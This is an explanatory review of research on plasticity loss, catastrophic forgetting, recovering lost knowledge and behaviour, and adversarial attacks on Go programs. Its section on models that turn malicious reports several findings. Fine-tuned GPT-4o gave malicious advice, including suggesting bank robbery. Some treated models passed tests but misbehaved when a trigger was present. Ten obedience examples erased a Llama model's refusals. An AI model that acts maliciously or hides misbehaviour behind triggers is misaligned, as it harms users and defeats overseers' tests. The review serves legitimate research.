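| 8 billion | 0.127 nats worse | 0.8 points worse | 1.1 points better |

The gains are small, but they suggest that a falling learning rate harms even models of 8 billion parameters. They also show that pretraining loss can be a misleading guide to the finished model, because a developer who used it to choose between these two models would pick the one that ends up worse.

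Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can also make a model more adaptable. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied its strength in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In a version of OLMo-2-1B trained on 140 tokens per parameter, tripling the usual setting raised the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 nats but improved results after fine-tuning. The researchers tested how well models learned new tasks, not what they forgot, and the models received far less pretraining per parameter than OLMo-1B. They also warn that for very large or heavily overtrained models, a lower pretraining loss may matter more than the extra adaptability.

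## Networks that lose the ability to learn

Testing a network on old material reveals forgetting but not loss of plasticity. To measure plasticity, researchers train the network on something new and compare how well it learns with how well it learned earlier, or with how well a network with fresh random weights learns the same thing.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained a small image classifier on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two categories, such as cats and houses, out of 1,000 from the ImageNet collection of photographs. These categories make almost half a million pairs, so the researchers could keep setting new tasks without making them harder. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then classified 200 new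 ones, without ever having to remember earlier pairs.

On early tasks, the network got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear network, and at some learning rates it did worse, even though a linear network has no hidden layers and can't build features of its own. The researchers saw the same pattern with many designs and training methods, though the decline began at different times.

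In a second experiment, an 18-layer ResNet learned five categories from CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting had little effect on the results. Up to 40 categories, it was more accurate than a fresh network trained on the same pictures, but by 100 it was 5% less accurate. Dohare and colleagues therefore don't expect loss of plasticity to matter much when a developer fine-tunes a model only a few times.

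The worst failure was in a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Even in an unchanging environment, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed on every attempt. Researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to the network forgetting how to walk and then being unable to relearn.

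They also tested the effect of size, using handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled in a new way for each task. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 to 10,000 units each, which gave them from about 100,000 to more than 200 million weights. The smallest lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some within 150 tasks. The largest network is enormous for reading digits, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

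### Dormant units and continual backpropagation

Networks lose the ability to learn partly because some units stop working. In most of these networks, a hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training can change a unit's weights so that the total is negative for every picture. The unit then always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and training stops adjusting it. In the shuffled-digit test, up to a quarter of the units had stopped working in this way after 800 tasks.

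During the decline, the weights also grew larger, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more alike. The researchers measured how alike the units were with effective rank, roughly the number of independent signals a layer produces. A layer with four equally strong signals has an effective rank of 4. If one signal has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

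A new network has none of these problems, because its weights are small, random and varied. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds fresh units throughout training. The algorithm scores each hidden unit's usefulness as a running average of the size of its output times the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights totalling 0.5 scores 0.05, while one with an output of 2 and weights totalling 3 scores 6.

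Occasionally, the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's output at first. The algorithm then protects the unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced only one of the 512 units in the last layer about every 200 steps.

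With this change, the network kept its plasticity for 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the deficit on CIFAR-100 disappeared. Its final accuracy on ImageNet was only slightly better than that of a network restarted from random weights for each task, but by the 5,000th task it got there in about ten passes through the pictures, compared with about 125 for the restarted network. Restarting always restores lost plasticity but erases everything the network knows, a loss that continual backpropagation mostly avoids.

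The algorithm doesn't prevent forgetting, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge. Its usefulness score reflects only the current data, so it may replace a unit that matters only for an earlier task.

Other methods also add variety or keep weights small. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds random noise, almost eliminated the loss of learning ability in the digit test, but only with the right amount of noise. A penalty on large weights was enough to prevent the loss on ImageNet but not in the digit test. In a preliminary comparison, ReDo, which resets inactive units by a different rule, helped the robot ant less than the penalty alone.

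Resetting units does not always help. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally did no better than ordinary training in another set of simulated robot tasks. It concludes that the main difficulty in those tasks was keeping old knowledge.

The standard tests may also exaggerate the problem by changing tasks abruptly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next, for example by averaging the old and new versions of a picture and gradually increasing the share of the new one. This greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. They attribute the improvement to small changes leaving the network close to a good solution, whereas a large change can leave it stuck far from any. Many real changes, such as shifts in the meanings of words, are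 gradual. But abrupt changes can't be the only cause, because the robot ant failed in surroundings that never changed.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese test

None of these experiments used a language model trained on ordinary text. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), a paper from the AI company Zyphra, tests such models. The researchers trained transformers on eight languages in turn (English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian), with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle.

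After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and then discarded the copy. The original never learned any Vietnamese, so every test measured how quickly the model could learn an unfamiliar language. The score was the area under the Vietnamese loss curve, in effect the average loss during this training, so a lower score means faster learning.

The researchers trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, with similar width-to-depth ratios. These counts exclude the embedding table, which holds the weights for each token in the vocabulary. At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese, presumably because some of what they had learned from other languages was useful. Then every model began to get worse at it. The researchers call this turning point the onset of plasticity loss and fitted a power law to it.

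| Parameters | Measured onset (tasks) | Onset in tokens | Onset from the fitted law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

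Larger models clearly lasted longer, but their lower learning rates may also have helped preserve their plasticity. The researchers chose the rates that worked best for the smallest and largest models and interpolated for the sizes in between, so the largest model trained at a third of the smallest one's rate.

The effects were small and did not resemble the robot ant's collapse. The 314-million-parameter model's score improved by more than 1.5% before it began to worsen, and the 53-million-parameter model's by 0.5%. The 27-million-parameter model's score began to worsen after 80 billion tokens, but took 320 billion to become worse than it had been after the first cycle. By comparison, the choice of the last language before the test could change a small model's score by 2%. To reduce this noise when identifying where the worsening began, the researchers used only tests that followed Chinese,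 German or Russian, and averaged neighbouring results.

A control experiment tested whether the models declined only because the language kept changing. The researchers trained three of the smaller models, with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, on a constant mixture of all eight languages. All three eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model's score became worse than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched. Switching languages therefore seems to speed up the loss but isn't necessary for it. No one ran this control on the larger models, where the result would matter more.

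### How far the onset law reaches

The fitted law is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the onset and P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. For a billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, so T is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues extrapolate only to 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but their formula can be applied to any size. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals for the fitted line, calculated from the eight measured onsets. They are valid only if the power law continues to hold.

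| Parameters | Predicted onset | 95% range | Tokens per parameter at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 4.2 trillion | 1,800 |
| 8 billion | 10 trillion | 2.6 to 39 trillion | 1,260 |
| 1 trillion | 544 trillion | 42 to 7,000 trillion | 540 |

All three predictions extrapolate far beyond the data. The largest model tested was a third the size of the first one in the table and less than a three-thousandth the size of the last. The prediction for a trillion parameters also depends heavily on which models are included in the fit. If we use only the four largest, the exponent falls to about 0.48 and the predicted onset to about 26 trillion tokens.

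The first prediction agrees fairly well with the catastrophic overtraining of OLMo-1B, which began to fine-tune less well after about 2.5 trillion tokens. The law also puts the onset for a 7-billion-parameter model at about 9 trillion tokens. That would explain why Springer and colleagues saw no decline in models of that size, which had trained on far fewer tokens. These comparisons are encouraging, but the second relies only on the absence of an effect, and the experiments measured different things. The causes may also differ, because Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining mainly to a falling learning rate, whereas the models that learned eight languages trained at a constant rate after a short warm-up.

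For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted onset is about 10 trillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion, so if the law is right, the last third of pretraining made the model slower to learn new material. Researchers still routinely fine-tune Llama models, so a model can evidently still learn after the onset. The onset is the point at which a model learns best, and the decline after it may be slow.

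Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent plasticity loss, because its onset is delayed less than proportionally as models grow. A model with ten times the parameters can train on 6.7 times as many tokens before the loss begins, which is about a third fewer tokens per parameter. The evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The exponent relating onset to model size has a standard error of 0.10, which with only eight models gives a 95% range of about 0.58 to 1.08, so the onset might grow in proportion to size. Including the embedding table in the parameter count also raises the exponent to about 1.5, although the count without it is probably a better guide to large models, in which embeddings are a small share of the total.

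The same law also suggests that present training runs may be too short for very large models to lose the ability to learn. It predicts that a trillion-parameter model would begin to lose this ability after 544 trillion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that model would train on only 20 trillion. A developer who kept to that ratio would not reach the onset until the model had about 10²⁰ parameters. Small models that developers train for a very long time are much more likely to reach it.

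Whether scale prevents the loss of learning ability or only delays it matters for some uses of a model but not others. If a developer trains a model once, fine-tunes it and freezes its weights, a long enough delay is sufficient. If the loss is only delayed, a system that keeps changing its weights as it works would eventually reach it, though an agent that learns from written notes while its weights stay fixed would not.

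### No single cause

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also checked their models for two of the changes that Dohare and colleagues had found in image networks, dormant units and growing weights. Both appeared, but neither matched the decline in learning in every model. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 1% of the layer's average. In the worst layer of the 106-million-parameter model, nearly 80% of the units were dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model, which had the most severe loss of plasticity, gained no dormant units after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse.

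Weight size was no better an explanation. The 53-million-parameter model kept getting better at learning Vietnamese for several cycles while its weights grew. The 106-million-parameter model got worse between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its weights shrank.

The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Some heads came to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, so they did little more than average it, while others concentrated on a few tokens. In one model, a whole layer narrowed its attention to a few tokens for several cycles and then recovered. The share of such heads rose before the decline began in some models and after it began in others. This makes a remedy harder to choose, because resetting dormant units can't fully fix a model that declines without more units going dormant.

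### Sutton and Javed's proposed cure

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson* and co-authored the 2024 study with Dohare, thinks better algorithms can solve both problems. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton was leaving John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time. He co-founded the new company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed.

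His proposed solution has two parts. The first gives every weight its own step size, which the network learns as it trains. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly change them. The second is a way to generate new units, as continual backpropagation does.

The model with two weights shows why the two parts belong together. It had learned to output 2 for the input (1,1), and then had to learn to output 0 for (1,0). Only the first weight affects the new answer, so the model could not learn the second task without damaging the first, whatever the step sizes. Now suppose we add a third weight that starts at zero and affects only the new answer. The old input becomes (1,1,0) and the new one becomes (1,0,1). Ordinary training divides the correction between the first and third weights and ends at (0.5, 1, −0.5), which lowers the old answer from 2 to 1.5. If the first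 weight has a step size of zero, the third makes the whole correction, and the weights end at (1, 1, −1), which gives the right answer for both inputs.

The hard part is learning which weights to keep fixed without knowing which old knowledge will matter later. Sutton and Javed describe a research plan that Sutton hopes to complete in "the next couple years", but they offer no results from a large language model. Javed also said that developers could not apply the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it could learn the step sizes along with everything else.

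In the podcast, Sutton described language models as both a good and a bad example of *The Bitter Lesson*. They make good use of computation, but they depend on a finite supply of human text and stop learning after release. On this view, larger models are useful, but someone still has to invent a method that lets them keep learning.

There is still little evidence that such methods work in language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list several ways of resetting units or weights but test none of them. They note that Cho and colleagues tested a method for preserving both plasticity and old knowledge in models with more than a billion parameters, but on only eight tasks, which may be too few for a loss of plasticity to appear.

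Stronger weight decay during pretraining, which Han and colleagues tested, is a much simpler remedy and the best tested at this scale. For models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the best setting they tried was ten times the usual value. They fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, so they didn't test whether the benefit lasts through a long series of tasks. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used the usual value throughout, so stronger weight decay might delay the loss of the ability to learn without making the model larger.

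## Whether lost knowledge and behaviour can be recovered

The simplest way to undo forgetting is to load a checkpoint saved before fine-tuning. This restores the old model exactly, whatever its size and however badly the fine-tuning went. But it also loses everything the fine-tuning taught, and recovering the old ability while keeping the new one is harder. In the model with two weights, going back from (0,1) to (1,1) recovers the old answer and loses the new one. No checkpoint contains (0,2), which gives both answers, because training never reached it. A developer can keep both versions and send each question to the better one, but neither version can answer a question that needs both kinds of knowledge.

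### Facts that a model stores but can't produce

Recovering a lost ability is easier if it is still somewhere in the weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is, using invented people so that they knew exactly which facts the model had learned and when. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and after that to answer questions about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

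To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so a copy could only get them right if it still stored them. Copies from the first 150 steps returned to nearly 100% accuracy and a copy from the end of the last stage reached 96%, so nearly all of the apparent forgetting was a loss of access to facts the model still stored.

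Behaviour can take even less training to recover. Training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ten examples of total obedience cut the share of harmful requests it resisted from 100% to zero, and training it on ten examples of refusals brought the share back to about 99%. But the test covered only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also have done well.

Zheng and colleagues had much less success without old data. Subtracting part of the weight changes raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 23%, or to 31% with a loss of about four points on the new ones. Accuracy on the old questions was 44% when they froze the model's lowest layers during the last training stage, and 77% when they replayed a fifth of the old data.

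Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model can partly recover old facts without retraining on any old data. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, so that no one in group A shared a home town with anyone in group B. Then they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then declined slowly and permanently. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of the old facts declined slowly without first collapsing.

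The collapse happens because questions about home towns resemble one another. The model represents each question with a shared component and one specific to the person. Early in fine-tuning, every new example raises the scores of towns on B's list, and the shared component causes the same increase when the model is asked about the old facts. Suppose the model gives a person's true home town a score of 5, the next-best town on A's list 3, and the best town on B's list 2. If fine-tuning adds 4 to every town on B's list, the model picks the wrong town, which now scores 6. But the true town still scores highest on A's list, so subtracting 4 from B's towns would restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores from their transformer's output, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

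The spontaneous return depends on normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales the internal signal to a fixed size. As the shared part of the signal grows, the part specific to each person shrinks. If the shared part becomes three times as large as the specific part, the specific part makes up 1/√10, or 32%, of the signal's length. At first this shrinkage helps with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned them, the large shared part interferes, and training reduces it again. In a simplified model without normalisation, the old facts never returned. The slow decline comes instead from small changes specific to each fact, which no common correction can undo.

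OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, also lost old facts and then recovered them when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes. It did not recover them when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product helps predict its maker, so the shared push stays useful and training never removes it. Most real training data contains such clues, so developers probably can't count on lost facts returning on their own.

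*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* gives a less encouraging measure of how much survives. It applied Ebbinghaus's relearning test to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 576 invented facts. For each fact, different copies of the model learned it, saw the same names and answers without the connection between them, or learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 other facts before the researcher taught them the original facts again, one at a time.

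Over the first few updates, the odds of the right answer rose about 19% more for facts the model had once known than for facts whose parts it had only seen separately. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the difference. But relearning a forgotten fact took only about 18% fewer updates than learning one the model had never seen.

The saving might be larger for facts a model has learned more thoroughly. Zheng's model was pretrained on its biographies for 80,000 steps, whereas the Qwen model's training stopped once it could answer at least 90% of the questions. The Qwen model had also only partially forgotten its facts when relearning began, although the advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. Attempts to cause complete forgetting damaged the whole model so badly that the comparison became meaningless.

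### Combining the old and new weights

A developer who still has the old weights can use them to help repair the new model instead of replacing it. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) subtract the old weights from the new ones and keep only the strongest parts of the difference. Like any table of numbers, the difference is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. They assume that a few strong patterns carry the new task and that the many weak ones are noise from training. In a square table, the method removes every pattern weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 9, 4, 1.3, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the median would be 1 and only the first two patterns would remain. The repair needs no data and no further training.

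Abro and Tahir fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven tasks each, then tested every version on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. In the worst case, training the Qwen model on medical questions cut its accuracy on mathematical word problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. A repair then recovered 88% of the lost accuracy, bringing it back to about 82%.

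The table compares the repair with three alternatives. The last column covers improvements that fine-tuning had brought on benchmarks other than the new task.

| Method | Damage undone or avoided | New-task accuracy kept | Other improvements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the strongest patterns | 81% | 97% | 73% |
| Averaging the old and new weights | 76% | 98% | 56% |
| Removing most of the individual weight changes | 87% | 78% | −6% |
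| Training a small adapter from the start | 86% | 95% | 5% |

Keeping the strongest patterns gives the best balance, but it leaves about a fifth of the damage unrepaired. It also causes new damage, since six of the 41 scores that fine-tuning had barely changed ended up at least three points below the original. Plain averaging did as well or better on six of the Llama model's seven tasks. Because the repair brings back the old weights themselves, its success doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still contained the lost abilities.

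Palit and colleagues did almost the opposite, removing the single strongest pattern from each weight change in OLMo 2 1B. This restored most of the old facts, including many that had never returned by themselves. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts, but it still recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. Evidently, the strongest pattern can contain both the new learning and the damage. There may be no general rule for which part to cut. In the Korean experiments, correcting the drifted vocabulary weights afterwards recovered almost nothing.

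### Models that turn malicious

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to ordinary questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank as a way to make money quickly.

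The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the version trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. 120 examples were enough to reduce the rate of misaligned answers to zero, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Training on correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

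These figures come from only 44 prompts, and the recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on unrelated good examples apparently stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but did not fully undo the training that caused it.

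Such a fast reversal would make sense if the original training had brought out a character the model could already imitate, instead of erasing its normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern that is most active on quotations from villains and other morally dubious people. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identified patterns that had become less active in misaligned models, and found that reactivating some of them restored good behaviour.

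This kind of steering worked less well in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning on risky financial advice had raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 41%, and steering it towards honesty lowered the rate only to 24% or 21%, depending on the method.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that some remedies hide the problem. They describe earlier work in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain triggers. Their own benchmark scores eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, because models that misbehave at nearly the same overall rate can do so in very different ways. A model could therefore regain its old overall score and still behave differently than before.

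Developers can sometimes avoid the damage by saving checkpoints during fine-tuning as well as before it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found that they learned the task before they became misaligned. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the last checkpoint without a significant change in general behaviour had on average 93% of the new skill, and at worst 75%. Going back to one of these checkpoints therefore preserves most of the new skill, which going back to the original weights would lose. However, an early checkpoint of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that had looked safe behaved much like the fully trained version under hostile prompts.

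Larger models in this study were more susceptible to misalignment (correlation 0.67). Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and they had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. These sizes don't mark a general threshold, since Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which other training data made a 14-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers 40% of the time. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment across eight models.

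*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that repeatedly training Qwen models on their own output increased misalignment, and that the increase grew steadily with model size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Part of that trend may reflect different starting points, because the smaller models were already more willing to go along with harmful requests. All of these comparisons measure how easily models go wrong, but they don't test whether larger models are easier or harder to correct.

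### Konduru's claim about size

Konduru makes a claim about recovery and model size using the Recoverability Factor, which measures the share of the divergence caused by fine-tuning that a repair removes. Doing nothing scores 0. Loading the old checkpoint scores 1, even though it discards everything the model learned from fine-tuning, so a high score doesn't mean a repair was useful.

The paper tested Qwen2.5 models and reports that recoverability after direct changes to their weights was 30% at 1.5 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 10% at 7 billion. It concludes that recovery gets worse with size. That conclusion depends entirely on the 7-billion-parameter model, since recoverability rose between the two smaller ones. However, the paper's description of its experiments lists only the two smaller models.

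The percentages also contradict another result in the same paper, which gives a factor of exactly zero at both 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. According to the paper, no one had kept a copy of the original weights, so the divergence was the same before and after the reset. Because the reset did nothing, the factor had to be zero, and it doesn't show whether retraining on a few old examples would have worked. For the percentages above zero, the paper mentions only "reset heuristics or partial restoration", which is too vague to show what the models recovered from.

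The same experiments suggest that the larger model was easier to disturb. The weakest change to the weights moved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs by 0.17 nats and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 0.36. The strongest change moved them by 14.7 and 15.6 nats, a difference of only about 6%. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and these figures again measure damage, not recovery.

Konduru recommends using a removable adapter instead, such as the added weights that LoRA trains. The paper reports 100% recovery with adapters at every model size, and much lower figures for direct changes to the weights. The 100% follows from the definitions. Removing the adapter leaves the original weights, so the remaining divergence is zero and the factor is 1, whatever the model's size. Ordinary fine-tuning would score the same if the developer restored a checkpoint saved beforehand, so the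 comparison is between keeping the original weights and losing them.

Adapters are still a practical way to keep the old weights. One copy of a large model can serve many tasks, with a small adapter file for each. But removing an adapter also removes what the model learned through it, and a model can forget a great deal while the adapter is attached. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting in models with adapters attached, and all of Schreiber and Goldstein's misaligned models had them. Abro and Tahir's adapters avoided most of the damage from full fine-tuning, but also produced almost none of its incidental benefits.

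How much a developer can recover therefore depends largely on what they have kept. With the old weights, they can undo any change completely, or undo most of the damage and keep most of the new skill. Without the old weights, a few good examples can restore some kinds of behaviour, and retraining on part of the old data can restore access to many facts. A fact that is gone, rather than just inaccessible, has to be taught again, perhaps with nearly as much training as the first time. Model size has not been shown to affect any of this. GPT-4o's quick recovery is encouraging for large models, but it involved only one model and one kind of damage. A proper test would damage models of several sizes equally and then give each the same repair.

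## Superhuman Go programs and language models under attack

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, but it loses most games in which its opponent uses a trick that beginners can easily learn to stop. This is the clearest counterexample to Branwen's prediction that robustness would come with ability.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search procedure uses those estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

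In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, it could run KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to that network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game to the full program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they switched to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

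The researchers trained their first adversary with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by luring KataGo into passing too early under the scoring rules of computer Go. A simple rule against early passing completely stopped this attack. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

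The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A human who counts the empty points beside the ring can see the danger much earlier. The adversary otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs beat it.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other superhuman programs share the weakness. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since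 beaten several more programs in the same way.

More search helped KataGo, but the gains were small for the amount of search added. The adversary won 97% of games in the main test, 41 of 50 when KataGo had a million visits per move, and 36 of 50 (72%) when it had ten million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search as in the main test, and takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

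KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to an AI in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a match result, but it agrees with the nine-stone win a few years earlier.

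### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, using about half as much computation as the first time, it won 47% of games against a patched network at 4,096 visits.

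Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In one, they trained a new version of the adversary and then a new version of KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because a ring can be too large to judge from local patterns.

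New adversaries beat all three defences, as the table shows. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the same project.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chosen positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on chosen positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
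| Trained on chosen positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Finding this attack took about 6% of the computation that went into the program it beat, compared with less than 5% for the separately trained adversary in the table.

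The defences did make attacks less effective at high levels of search. The original adversary had still succeeded easily there, whereas the one that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any one fixed attack took little compute. After nine rounds, their program beat every earlier adversary in the series nearly every time, given a little search. It failed against opponents that were free to look for new attacks, and they usually found another kind of ring. To a human, these variants look much alike and are about equally easy to stop.

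A likely reason is that rings are rare in self-play, so the program gets little training on them. Once an adversary wins with one kind of ring, its training also doesn't push it to find another, so each round of defence covers only a small part of what the program is missing. More rounds might eventually cover the rest. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in this experiment, taking 18 times as much computation as training against them.

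The vision transformer also failed, so the convolutional design can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but they did not test this.

### Model size and defensive training in language models

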